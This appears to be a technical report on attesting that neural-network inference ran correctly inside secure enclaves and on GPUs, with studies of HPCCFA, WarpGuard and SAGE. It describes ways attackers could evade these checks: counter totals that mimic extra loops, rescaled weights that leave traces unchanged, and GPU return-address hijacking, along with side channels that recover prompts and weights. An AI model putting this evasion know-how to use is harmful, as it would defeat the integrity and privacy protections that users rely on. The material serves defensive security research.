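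Checking also uses processor time that the 5% figure leaves out. The verifier takes 28.46 microseconds per request and runs on a separate thread, which keeps a processor core busy even while it waits for the next batch. The recorder contains 47,542 instructions, about ten times as many as the signing service without its libraries. This code runs in the same enclave as the program, so a mistake in it could give an attacker another way in. A compromised program might also send records designed to attack the verifier, so the code that reads incoming records in the verifier's enclave is under 30 lines long.

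### A neural network from 1995

*SGXoMeter* (Mahhouk, 2021) describes the benchmark suite as a port of a single-threaded suite from the mid-1990s, long before SGX. Its neural network learns to recognize letters drawn on a 5-by-7 grid. The network has 35 inputs, 8 units in a middle layer and 8 outputs, according to the original source code (Grehan, 1995, *nbench1.h*). That makes 35 × 8 + 8 × 8 = 344 weights, whereas a single 4,096-by-4,096 layer of a language model has 16.8 million.

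The benchmark also measures training instead of inference. In each iteration, the program sets the weights to random values, then repeatedly runs the network and adjusts the weights until the network's errors are small. The fall from 192.77 to 1.00 iterations per second is therefore a fall in complete training runs per second, and does not directly measure the change in inference requests per second.

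Still, the forward pass in this benchmark uses the same nested loops as the layers of a current model. The result is good evidence that recording every block of a simple loop around one multiplication adds extremely high overhead, whether the loop runs 35 or 4,096 times.

This is weak evidence of how much recording would slow an optimized inference engine. Such an engine uses vector instructions, which multiply several pairs of numbers at once, and writes out many passes of a loop between jumps. It makes fewer records per multiplication, but each multiplication takes less time, so the ratio of recording time to computing time could rise or fall. A current engine also divides the work among many threads, while GuaranTEE's prototype has one thread for the program and one for the verifier. Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, for which *WarpGuard* (2026) has a separate tracing component.

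Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) describe an unrelated system, also called *GuaranTEE*, that runs a more modern neural network, a 16-megabyte model for recognizing images. They ran it in a Realm under Arm's CCA, on a simulator because no suitable hardware was available. Each inference needed 1.62 times as many instructions as in an ordinary virtual machine, mainly because the hypervisor goes through more layers of software to manage a Realm. The system does not record control flow, so this figure covers only the overhead of isolation. The simulator also lacked a component that even launch attestation needs.

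### Counting events from the firmware

Pott and colleagues criticize the earlier GuaranTEE for depending on a recorder inside an enclave that an attacker may fully control. Their scheme, HPCCFA, measures from outside the enclave and needs no new hardware because it uses the performance counters in modern processors. These counters, which programmers normally use to find slow parts of a program, count events such as completed instructions, branches and loads from memory.

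HPCCFA runs on Keystone, where trusted firmware called the security monitor handles every switch into and out of an enclave. The monitor starts the counters just before the enclave runs and stops them when the enclave exits. It then saves the counts and the address the program had reached. The program can't configure the counters or alter the saved values.

A second enclave on the same machine checks these counts. The program's enclave identifies this verifier by its hash, which the launch measurement covers. The monitor won't run the program until that verifier is attached, so a remote user can learn from the launch report that the program runs only under this check. GuaranTEE's clients can't learn this from the service they use.

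The monitor also holds back output until the check is complete. An enclave normally exchanges data with the rest of the machine through a region of shared memory. In HPCCFA, the monitor closes this region to the host when the program starts. After each exit, the monitor passes the counts to the verifier and reopens the region only if they are valid. Otherwise it stops the program. An attacker can still hijack the program and read its secrets, but the program must exit before it can send them anywhere, and the exit triggers the check. The verifier can therefore check a whole stretch of execution at once without letting the attacker exploit the delay.

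Even with shared memory closed, a hijacked program could still leak data through covert channels, for example by changing the state of the processor's caches to signal to another program. Pott and colleagues leave such channels outside their threat model, but they suggest that regular checks triggered by a timer would at least limit how much an attacker could leak this way.

### Working out a path from totals

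The counters record only totals for each segment (the stretch of execution between two exits), not individual jumps. The verifier must decide whether any permitted path could have produced those totals.

Only events that occur the same number of times whenever the same code runs can be used. The number of completed instructions is predictable in this way, but cache misses vary from run to run. Pott and colleagues tested each type of instruction on their processor and listed which counters it changed. From this list, they can calculate the counts for any basic block without running it.

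The verifier first finds every route through the control-flow graph from one exit to the next that does not go round a loop. It keeps track of which function called which, so that a return leads back to the right caller. For each route, let p be the list of counts that the route itself would produce, and let vᵢ be the list of counts that one pass through loop i would add. If m is the list of counts actually measured, the verifier looks for numbers xᵢ such that

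m = p + Σᵢ xᵢvᵢ.

Each xᵢ is the number of passes through a loop, so it must be zero or a positive whole number. The verifier accepts the segment if it finds a solution for at least one route.

The dot product from the previous section has one loop. Suppose the three counters record instructions, branches and loads, and that the route A, B, D produces p = (8, 2, 0), while each pass adds v₁ = (6, 2, 2). A correct run with 512 passes gives

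m = (8, 2, 0) + 512 × (6, 2, 2) = (3,080, 1,026, 1,024),

and the verifier accepts it with x₁ = 512. The truncated run gives (1,544, 514, 512), and the verifier accepts that too, with x₁ = 256.

Now suppose an attacker makes the program run an extra fragment of code with 5 instructions, 1 branch and 1 load. The total becomes (3,085, 1,027, 1,025). Subtracting p leaves 1,025 branches. Each pass adds two branches, so no whole number of passes can produce that count, and the verifier rejects the run.

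However, if the same segment contained a second loop with v₂ = (5, 1, 1), the attack would go unnoticed. The extra fragment would look exactly like one pass through that loop, so the verifier would accept the total with x₁ = 512 and x₂ = 1.

Adding more loops or running them for longer makes such coincidences more likely. With only the instruction counter and two loops of 5 and 6 instructions, the loops can't add up to 19, but they can add up to every larger whole number, so any attack that pushed the total above 19 would pass. Additional counters make a match harder because all the totals must fit at once, but only if those counters record events that occur in the program.

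To simplify the calculation, HPCCFA lets an outer loop's neighbours in the graph contribute passes independently, even where the program could reach one loop only through another. This further weakens the check, because it accepts some impossible combinations. In return, HPCCFA accepts every valid run as long as the graph is complete, so it avoids the false alarms of the statistical methods.

### Results on a cryptographic program

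Pott and colleagues tested HPCCFA on a program that uses TweetNaCl, a very small cryptographic library, to create a key pair, sign a short message and verify the signature. They simulated attacks by taking the trace of a normal run and removing, replacing or inserting one basic block. The test was demanding because most real attacks would need larger changes.

The program originally exited only seven times, which left so many possible routes between exits that a file listing them was several gigabytes. Pott and colleagues therefore added 24 exits before the first experiment, which divided the run into 30 segments. They then tried more counters and finally added another 49 exits to the code. Some were inside nested loops, so the program reached them many thousands of times.

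| Setup | Segments | Changed segments rejected | Rejected, weighted by instructions | Running time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 counters | 30 | 74–75% | 0% | 1.88 s | 1 min 29 s |
| 17 counters | 30 | 89–91% | 0–13% | not measured | 1 min 40 s |
| 17 counters, more exits | 102,619 | 100% | 100% | 11.7 s | 23 min 13 s |

The percentages are rounded. The program took 0.81 seconds without HPCCFA and 14.44 times as long in the last setup, not counting verification.

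The two detection rates differ so much because the segments vary in length, from fewer than 100 instructions to more than 100 million across the test programs. The first rate counts every segment equally, and the verifier did well on the many short ones. The second weights each segment by its number of instructions. The signing program did nearly all its work in a few long segments full of loops, where the verifier caught almost nothing. Adding counters helped little, because most of them recorded types of instruction that this program hardly used.

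The exits inside loops solved the problem by shortening the segments, so each had few loops and small totals. But no single machine has achieved the result in the last row. The test board can read only three counters at once, so Pott and colleagues simulated the values of all 17. Their prototype also writes the counts to a file for a Python program on a separate Intel server to check, so the verification doesn't yet happen inside an enclave.

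If the monitor held back the output until this verification finished, the recipient would wait more than 23 minutes for less than a second of computation. Only 788 of the 102,619 segments were distinct, so reusing earlier verdicts would reduce the verification time to 1 minute 9 seconds. Pott and colleagues expect that a better implementation could halve the measurement overhead. At present, each exit goes through the host programs of both enclaves, with eight switches between programs. The monitor could instead handle the added exits itself by saving the counts and immediately resuming the program.

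Moving HPCCFA to the processors used in commercial services would also need the manufacturers' help. Pott and colleagues found usable counters on Intel processors, and Intel TDX has a trusted software module that could take the monitor's place, but only Intel can change that module.

### What this implies for matrix multiplication

Pott and colleagues did not test HPCCFA on a neural network, so its overhead there has to be inferred. A program that multiplies matrices spends nearly all its time in loops. If one segment covered a whole model, which has many kinds of loop, HPCCFA would probably perform as badly as it did on the long segments of the signing program.

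Shorter segments would add a lot of running time. In the signing program, about 102,600 extra measurements took 9.8 seconds, or roughly 96 microseconds each. A layer with 4,096 outputs would need 4,096 measurements if the program exited after each output. At that rate, the measurements would add about 0.4 seconds for one layer and one word fragment. Exiting after each of the layer's 16.8 million multiplications would add about 27 minutes. A server processor would take the measurements faster than this small board, but it would also do the multiplications faster.

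Matrix multiplication has an advantage over cryptography here because it is extremely regular. All 4,096 segments in the example would normally produce the same counts, so the verifier could check one and reuse the verdict. The number of passes through each loop is also known in advance from the sizes of the matrices. Pott and colleagues suggest giving the verifier such information about loops, but leave it to future work. In the dot product, the verifier would then require x₁ to be 512 instead of accepting any whole number, and it would reject the truncated run.

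With every loop count fixed, each route would have only one valid total, however long the segment was. The program might then need few additional exits, and the slowdown could be much smaller than 14-fold. An attacker could still escape detection by replacing some of the code with code that produced the same totals.

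## How much of a neural network's computation shows in its control flow?

If a verifier can work out every loop count in a matrix multiplication before the program runs, the control-flow trace contains no information about the numbers the program multiplied. The trace would be the same if every weight were zero. Whether this is true of a whole network depends on how many of its jumps are determined by data.

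Programmers often look for bugs with fuzzers, which change a program's input at random and keep the changes that make it run new code. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that this works poorly for neural networks because many branches in the code depend on the sizes of the matrices. Different inputs therefore often take the same branches but produce different outputs. The paper's tool instead looks for new patterns in the network's intermediate values.

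*DeepXplore* (2017) reports that running each network on ten random inputs executed every line of its Python code but activated at most 34% of its neurons, the units that each compute one weighted sum. In networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the inputs activated 1.5% or less. Lines of Python are a much coarser measure than jumps in compiled code, so the ten runs may still have taken different paths through that code.

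### Layers with fixed loops

*Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) examined the common layers in Torch, a machine-learning framework, for branches and memory accesses that depend on the input. It found none in dense layers, where each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, or in convolution layers, which slide a small grid of weights over an image and compute a weighted sum at each position. Applying a 3-by-3 grid at 1,024 positions takes 9,216 multiplications for each pair of input and output channels, whatever the image shows.

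The same is true of batch normalization, which adjusts values using constants from training, and mean pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its average. Grover and colleagues report that matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the computation in many networks, so most of the work leaves the same trace for every input of the same size.

Language models also have attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. For each position i, the layer computes a score Sᵢⱼ for every position j that it may draw on. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax:

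Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ).

The loops run over positions, so the number of iterations depends on the length of the text but not on its words. In a model that processes text from left to right, position t needs t scores, so a text of 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) needs 500,500 scores each time the model computes attention over it.

Some fast implementations are less regular. Large scores would make the exponentials too big for the number format, so programs usually subtract the row's largest score from every score first. This doesn't change the result, because the factor it introduces cancels. But a program that reads the scores in blocks doesn't know the largest one in advance, so it keeps a running maximum. When a new block raises the maximum from m to m′, the program multiplies its partial sums by exp(m − m′) to correct them.

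FlashAttention-4, which computes attention on GPUs, skips this correction unless the maximum has risen by more than a threshold, so whether the correction runs depends on the scores, according to *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026). *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes a program that subtracts a fixed number instead of the maximum. The correction factor is then always one, so the program omits the correction. A layer's mathematical definition therefore doesn't determine whether its trace varies with the input.

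### Branches that depend on the numbers

After computing its sums, a layer applies an activation function to each one. One such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. Torch implements it by testing whether the value is at or below zero and overwriting it if so. Grover and colleagues found tests of this form in 15 of Torch's 18 activation functions. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, also uses a test. It compares each value with the largest so far and replaces the stored value if the new one is larger.

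A classifier does the same when it picks the class with the highest score, and here the branches can reveal the answer. Suppose the scores are 2, 5, 3 and 7. The program stores the first score, replaces it with the second, and later replaces that with the fourth. The last replacement identifies the winner, so an ordered log of the branches shows that the program chose the fourth class, even though the log contains no scores. C-FLAT's shorter record of a loop would show only that two passes replaced the stored score and one did not. Scores of 2, 5, 7 and 3 would produce the same record, but the third class would win.

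A compiler does not always turn a test in the source code into a jump. Many processors have a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. The program continues with the next instruction either way, so a ReLU compiled to a conditional move leaves nothing in the control-flow trace.

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) compiled the ReLU of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a small inference engine, both without optimization and with the compiler's setting for compact code. The first build used a jump and the second a conditional move. The model and source code were the same in both cases, so a verifier has to analyse the compiled program.

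Spielman and colleagues also found input-dependent branches in two smooth activation functions, sigmoid and tanh. Grover and colleagues had judged the control flow of these functions to be independent of the input because their formulas contain no conditions. But both formulas contain an exponential, and the exponential function in SGX's standard library can return in 11 different ways, depending on its argument. If the argument is above about 88.72, for example, the result is too large for the number format and the function returns after 17 instructions.

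The survey by Spielman and colleagues covers several frameworks. "Varies" in this table means that they found memory accesses or instructions that depend on the input:

| Framework | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro, no optimization | varies | varies | varies |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro, optimized for size | fixed | varies | varies |
| TensorFlow Lite | fixed | fixed | fixed |
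| TensorFlow on a CPU | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| PyTorch | fixed | varies | fixed if the processor has suitable vector instructions |

The larger frameworks have fewer such branches mainly because they use vector instructions, which branching would slow down. PyTorch's softmax checks at run time which instructions the processor supports, then picks a vector version or an ordinary one. Inside an SGX enclave, that information typically comes from the host, which the verifier does not trust, so even an unmodified engine's normal path may depend partly on the host.

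### Choices that change the amount of work

A language model's trace also varies because answers differ in length. The model produces one token at a time until it generates an end-of-sequence token (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SparSEEty*), so the number of passes through the outermost loop depends on the answer. A verifier can't know this number in advance, but it can count the tokens in the answer and check that the trace matches.

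Choosing each token may also leave a record in the control flow. Many services sample tokens at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. A simple sampling program draws a number between 0 and 1, then goes through the vocabulary adding up probabilities until the total exceeds that number. If the loop makes 5,000 passes, it has chosen the 5,000th token in the vocabulary. The trace therefore identifies the chosen token but provides no evidence that the probabilities were correct.

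Some models can exit early, skipping the remaining layers when an intermediate result seems certain enough. The trace shows how many layers ran. In mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Picking 8 of 64 experts allows about 4.4 billion combinations in a single layer.

The trace shows which combination of experts was used if the engine loops over all the experts and skips the unused ones. An engine could instead call one function eight times, passing it the address of a different expert's weights each time. The jumps could then be the same for every combination, with only the memory addresses differing, and control-flow attestation does not record those addresses.

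PowerInfer, the engine that Jo and colleagues studied, skips work at a much finer scale. When ReLU sets a neuron's value to zero, the weights that would multiply it in the next layer can't affect the result, so PowerInfer doesn't read them. The savings can be large, because in the models that Jo and colleagues profiled, a neuron was active for only 1.5% to 26% of tokens on average, depending on the model. As a result, even the matrix multiplication no longer has a fixed pattern of work.

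### Different answers with the same trace

Even with branches in every ReLU, the trace may not determine the output. Take a network with two inputs and give it (1, 2). Its first layer has the identity matrix as its weights, so it passes the inputs on unchanged:

h₁ = 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1,
h₂ = 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.

Both values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and takes the "positive" branch twice. The output layer has weights (1, 1) and returns 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.

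Suppose an attacker replaces the output weights with (1, −1). The output becomes 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1. The program still makes the same number of passes through the same loops, and both ReLUs take the same branch as before, so the two traces are identical and even a path check accepts both.

In a network of any size, an attacker can set the output layer's weights to anything without changing the control-flow trace if that layer comes after the last branch that depends on data.

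However, if the program then used a branch to turn the number into a decision, such as "approve" for a positive output and "refuse" for a negative one, the branch would go one way for 3 and the other way for −1. A graph check would still accept both, because the program permits both decisions. A path check could reject the wrong decision, but only if the verifier had the right decision to compare it with. The verifier would generally have to run the network itself to get the right decision, and it would then have the answer without needing the trace.

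Changes to earlier layers can also go unnoticed, even if a ReLU branch follows every sum. Consider a network without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. It computes

f(x) = V · ReLU(Wx),

where W and V are the weights of its two layers. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). If an attacker multiplies all of W by c, every sum keeps its sign and every branch goes the same way, but the output is c times as large. With c = 10, the example returns 30 instead of 3.

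In a deeper network of this type, the factor passes through all the later layers. The results of max pooling and of choosing the highest score also stay the same, because scaling all the values by a positive number does not change which one is largest. This holds for every input, so a verifier could not detect the change by comparing traces on more test cases. In a network with biases, scaling one layer's weights alone could change some signs, but an attacker could restore the exact match by also multiplying the biases of that layer and every later layer by c.

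A classifier scaled like this picks the same class but reports the wrong confidence. If the scores for two classes are 1 and 2, softmax gives the second class a probability of 73%. If they are 10 and 20, it gives 99.995%.

A general limit underlies these examples. If a program can produce N different traces, the traces divide its executions into at most N classes. A verifier that has only the trace can't distinguish two executions in the same class.

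For a program whose loops and branches depend only on the sizes of its inputs, N is 1 for each set of sizes. With k ReLU branches, N is at most 2ᵏ. The small network above has two ReLUs, so it has at most four traces. Its input is two numbers, and if each is 32 bits, there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. At least 2⁶² of them must therefore produce the same trace, even with the weights fixed.

The number of traces is often far below 2ᵏ, because many combinations of branches cannot occur. In a network with two inputs and no biases, each first-layer neuron divides the input plane along a straight line through the origin. A hundred neurons divide it into at most 200 sectors. Each first-layer branch goes the same way for every input in a sector, so these branches produce at most 200 patterns instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

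Shortening the records reduces the number further. C-FLAT can produce only 513 different records for a layer of 512 ReLUs, because its loop counts show how many neurons were active but not which ones.

Control flow shows much more of the computation in a decision tree, another kind of machine-learning model. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, such as whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 a year. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The path ends at one leaf, so a verifier who has the tree can read the prediction from the trace without seeing the input. This works only if the predictions are part of the measured code. If the program keeps them in a table of data, an attacker can overwrite a leaf's prediction without changing the path to it.

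The path through a ReLU network shows which neurons were active, and for a given set of active neurons, the network's output is a linear function of the input. The example network computes x₁ + x₂ when both neurons are active and x₁ when only the first is. The verifier needs the weights to know the function and also needs the input to calculate the prediction.

### What researchers have recovered from executions

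Side-channel studies offer evidence of how much information real executions contain. Researchers try to learn about a program inside an enclave from traces such as its timing or the memory pages it uses. These traces usually show the program's branches less precisely than a control-flow recorder would, so a full log should contain at least as much information about the branches.

*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) timed individual instructions in SGX enclaves and worked out from the timings which functions and basic blocks had run. Its system, DLS, used this to recover a network's architecture, meaning the number of layers, their types and settings such as their sizes. On 100 randomly generated networks in each inference engine, the average accuracy was 97.3% for Darknet, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime.

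Different types of layer call different sequences of functions. In Darknet, a typical convolution layer rearranges the image, multiplies matrices, adds biases and applies an activation function, while a softmax layer calls only the softmax function. Dropout and cost layers run identical instructions during inference, so DLS had to distinguish them by the layers before and after them.

Loop counts then reveal the sizes. In a dense layer, for example, the loop that adds the biases makes one pass for each output. DLS was less reliable where it had only one function to work from, as with max pooling in Darknet, where it found the correct block size in 71% of cases. Park and colleagues attribute the misidentified functions mainly to timing noise, which a log of the jumps would not have.

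This suggests that a verifier can learn something from a trace that launch attestation leaves out. For example, the engine by Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis would leave a trace that depends on the model's architecture, though its launch measurement does not. A verifier could detect a provider that promised a large network but ran one with fewer layers. However, DLS does not recover weights. The traces of two networks with the same architecture but different training would differ only at data-dependent branches.

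Where the code has such branches, they can reveal a lot about the network's answer. Grover and colleagues recorded which way the ReLU branches went in two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs of ten kinds of object. They then trained a simple classifier to guess each network's answer from the branches in its last ReLU layer alone. It was right for 97% of the digits and 71% of the photographs, compared with accuracies of 99% and 79% for the networks themselves.

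This is compatible with the weight-swap example, because the classifier learned from a network with fixed weights. If an attacker changed only the output weights, the ReLU branches would not change and the classifier would keep predicting the old answers. A verifier could compare that prediction with the network's answer, but untampered runs would also produce mismatches about 3% of the time for the digits and 29% for the photographs.

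Jo and colleagues ran language models with PowerInfer in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX and reconstructed both prompts and responses by observing which weights the engine skipped. Records of 100 neurons in the first layer, under 0.03% of the total, were enough. The reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference, where 1 is a perfect match. Each neuron is either on or off, so 100 neurons allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary.

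They could identify the input from the record only because they already knew most of the model's weights. For each token, they computed the pattern that a candidate would produce and compared it with the observed one, starting with the candidates to which the model assigned the highest probability. When the model had a private add-on whose weights they did not know, they had to monitor 400 neurons instead of 100.

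Spielman and colleagues did the reverse, using known inputs to recover unknown weights. Their main test was a small network that predicts insurance costs, running in an SGX enclave. They chose the inputs and observed which of the exponential function's return cases each neuron in the first layer reached. From this they recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in that layer, with an average error below 1% after about 20 runs per parameter, or some 24,000 runs in total.

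A single run shows only the range each neuron's sum fell in, so it is weak evidence about any particular weight. In a separate test on a smaller network, Spielman and colleagues recovered only partial information about the second layer. An experimenter can feed any numbers into the first layer, but later layers receive only what the earlier ones output.

The verifier has a different problem. It usually knows which weights the provider should have used and wants to know whether the provider used them. If it also knows the input, it can compute the expected branches and compare them with the trace. Random changes to a large network's weights would probably flip some ReLU branches, but a deliberate change can leave them all unchanged, as the scaling example shows.

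### Code that hides its data

If a verifier can learn about the data from a program's branches, anyone else who observes them can too, so security engineers try to remove such branches. Qu, Ateniese and colleagues explain in *TENNOR* (2026) that branches, loop bounds and memory indices in oblivious code must not depend on secret data. They may depend on public information, such as the length of the input.

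Removing branches that depend on private data adds little to the running time of ordinary networks. Grover and colleagues built a tool that finds these branches in Torch's source code and replaces them with conditional moves. They converted 11 image-recognition networks and logged every instruction and memory address while the networks processed their test images. The logs differed between images before the conversion, but the researchers found no differences afterwards. The change added about 1% to the running time on average, because these networks spend so little of their time on such branches.

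Networks that skip inactive neurons are harder to convert, because their speed comes from doing different work for different inputs. TENNOR trains networks whose output layers have up to hundreds of thousands of neurons. For each training example, it selects a small set of neurons that are likely to matter. It hides this selection by using sorting and table lookups whose memory accesses do not depend on the private values.

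In a TDX virtual machine, TENNOR ran 13 to 470 times as fast as a baseline that used Path ORAM, a general method of hiding memory accesses by adding extra ones and shuffling the data. One training run that would have taken 208 hours took about 26 minutes. These results are for training, but the selection step resembles the one that makes sparse inference fast.

Qu and colleagues claim that TENNOR's algorithm is oblivious, but they do not claim this for the whole compiled program, because compiler optimizations could undo it. TENNOR also treats the positions of non-zero input values as public, so its accesses can still vary with those positions. A verifier would therefore have to test whether the compiled program leaves the same trace for all private values.

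If the code's control flow does not depend on the user's data or the model's weights, the trace contains no information about them. A handwritten 3 would leave the same trace as an 8, so the classifier that guessed digits with 97% accuracy could not tell them apart. Making the code safer for users in this way therefore removes information about the data and weights from the trace.

It also makes the path check much easier. The verifier needs only one expected path for each architecture and set of public sizes, and can compute it without seeing anyone's prompt. Any departure from that path, including a loop that stopped halfway, like the truncated dot product, means something went wrong. The architecture also remains visible. Park and colleagues expect that removing branches on secret data would do little to stop DLS, because the remaining instructions still form recognizable patterns.

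## Can the trace follow the computation onto a GPU?

A verifier can check code that has only one expected path very strictly, but only if it has a trace from the processor that does the arithmetic. For large models, that processor is usually a GPU. C-FLAT, GuaranTEE and HPCCFA all monitor the CPU, so their traces don't cover the work it sends to the GPU.

### What the CPU's trace leaves out

The CPU gives a GPU work by sending it GPU kernels, which are programs that run on many threads at once. A typical inference program first reserves GPU memory and copies the weights and the input into it. For each kernel, it then calls a launch function with a pointer to the kernel, the number of thread blocks and the number of threads in each. At the end it copies the result back.

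A kernel's instructions are in the GPU's own format, and no jump in the CPU's program leads to them, so they are only data in the CPU's control-flow graph. The CPU's trace shows that the program reached a launch call, but not which kernel the call launched or what that kernel did. *WarpGuard*, by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, points out that the software that launches kernels does not check whether it has the intended one either.

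The launch settings are data too. Suppose a layer with 4,096 outputs uses one thread for each output, in 32 blocks of 128 threads. If an attacker changes the stored number of blocks to 16, the GPU computes only half of the outputs, but the CPU still makes the same jumps.

### Evidence from before a kernel runs

A confidential GPU produces its own launch attestation. NVIDIA has left much of this process undocumented for its H100, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it. While starting up, the GPU derives a signing key from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine then requests a report signed with that key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the installed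 driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report. If they match, the user can let the GPU accept work.

All this happens before the virtual machine sends the GPU any kernels. The kernels cross the bus encrypted, like the other data, and the GPU's report is the same whichever kernels and weights the virtual machine sends. For NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the user checks one report on the virtual machine and another on the GPU.

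Gu and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in the transfers between the CPU and the GPU. They found that a malicious host could alter unencrypted pointers on the channel that the driver uses to manage the GPU, and so reorder, repeat or drop commands. They could not determine how well the system protects the transfers made by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, because the relevant software is closed-source.

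*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds a hash of the machine-learning application itself. A module in the virtual machine's operating system computes the hash, and a separate service releases the decryption keys only if the hash is on the user's list. This identifies the application more precisely, but it is still only a measurement.

*SAGE* checks the kernel on the GPU. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, built it for the A100, which has no confidential mode, so the verifier can't rely on a signing key in the chip. It relies on timing instead:

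1. An SGX enclave on the same machine loads a checking program onto the GPU and sends it random challenges.
2. The checking program computes a checksum over its own code, reading it in an order that depends on the challenges and keeping the whole GPU busy.
3. The enclave computes the same checksum. It accepts the GPU's answer only if it is correct and arrives in time, because a modified checking program would need extra instructions to hide the modification.
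4. The checking program agrees on a secret key with the enclave, computes a SHA-256 hash of the user's kernel together with a fresh random number, and calls the kernel directly.

The timing margin is very small. An honest checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964. Adding one no-op instruction to the checksum code raised the time to at least 0.4966 seconds. They took these measurements without the self-modifying code that their design needs against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the checking program. With that code, the checksum ran at only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, which leaves an attacker some time to spare. Another version ran at full speed, but the enclave's side of the calculation then took 2,337 seconds on an Intel processor.

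After the check, the kernel runs at normal speed, but the user has to repeat the whole procedure before running another kernel. If a network used 50 separate kernels, the GPU would spend about 25 seconds on checksums in each pass. *SAGE* also requires the user to trust the GPU's driver and the CUDA software.

A confidential GPU's report covers the platform but not the kernels that run on it. *SAGE* hashes the code of one kernel and leaves out the firmware. Neither method covers what happens after the kernel starts.

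### Hijacking a running kernel

The CUDA language is based on C and C++, so CUDA kernels can have the same memory bugs as CPU programs. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) showed that attackers can use these bugs to redirect a kernel on recent NVIDIA GPUs. Each thread has a stack that holds its return addresses, and a kernel that writes past the end of an array can overwrite them. Earlier researchers had concluded that attackers could hardly do this, because the GPU kept return addresses in an undisclosed place.

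GPUs also lack some basic protections that CPUs have, so programs can execute data as code and write to the memory that holds code. Guo and colleagues found useful gadgets in a library that CUDA loads into GPU memory with every program. They used their techniques to change the weights of neural networks, which in the worst case reduced accuracy to that of random guessing. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) studies return-address attacks on NVIDIA GPUs further and calls for protection designed for GPUs.

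### One record for 32 threads

Lindenmeier and colleagues published WarpGuard in July 2026 as the first control-flow attestation system to cover a CPU and GPU together. They designed it for robots, where a safety monitor could stop the motors if the trace looked wrong.

The main difficulty is the number of threads. If each of the 4,096 threads in the example layer ran a loop 4,096 times and recorded every pass, the layer would produce 16.8 million records.

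WarpGuard reduces this number by recording warps instead of threads. A warp is a group of 32 threads that execute the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data. As long as the threads follow the same path through the code, their 32 records would be identical, so the lowest-numbered active thread writes one for the whole warp. The example layer has 128 warps and would produce 524,288 records of 16 bytes each, for a trace of about 8.4 megabytes instead of 268.

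Threads in a warp can take different paths at a branch. Suppose a kernel applies ReLU with a jump, and 20 of the 32 sums are positive. The warp then diverges, and the hardware runs one group of threads while the other waits, runs the other group, and later rejoins them. Each group writes its own records, so WarpGuard captures both paths. Each record also contains the active mask, 32 bits that show which threads were running. In this example, the mask would show which neurons were active.

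In practice, a GPU trace will rarely contain this much information about the data. Waiting for the other group takes time, so programmers and compilers avoid such branches. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe branches that depend on run-time data as extremely rare on GPUs.

### Joining the CPU and GPU traces

Tracing each kernel is not enough, because an attacker could make the CPU launch the wrong kernel, which would then run normally. WarpGuard therefore intercepts every launch and records the callsite (the place in the CPU's program that made the call), a hash that identifies the kernel, the numbers of blocks and threads, and a counter that links the launch to the GPU records that follow.

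The verifier has a control-flow graph for the CPU's program and another for each kernel. A policy for each callsite connects them by listing the kernels and launch settings allowed there. The design covers five kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the verifier should find | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU control-flow hijacking | An address stored by the CPU's program | A jump missing from the CPU's graph | None; the prototype does not check CPU traces |
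| GPU control-flow hijacking | A return address in a GPU thread's stack | A jump missing from the kernel's graph | One attack, detected |
| Kernel manipulation | A kernel's code, before it reaches the GPU | A kernel hash that matches no known kernel | None |
| Kernel substitution | Which of the known kernels runs | A kernel that the policy does not allow at this callsite | None |
| Launch manipulation | The number of blocks or threads | Settings that the policy does not allow | None |

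The launch check would catch the attack that started 16 blocks instead of 32, but the kernel's own graph would not, because the 16 blocks that ran would follow permitted paths.

WarpGuard applies a graph check inside a kernel, so the truncated dot product would pass on a GPU as it does on a CPU. However, the records contain enough information to count the passes through each loop. A verifier that knew the matrix sizes could use the records for a path check, but Lindenmeier and colleagues did not build such a check.

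### The tests

The test machine was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other embedded devices. Its CPU and GPU share 8 gigabytes of memory. WarpGuard inserts its recording code into compiled programs as they run, so it works without source code, even on closed-source libraries.

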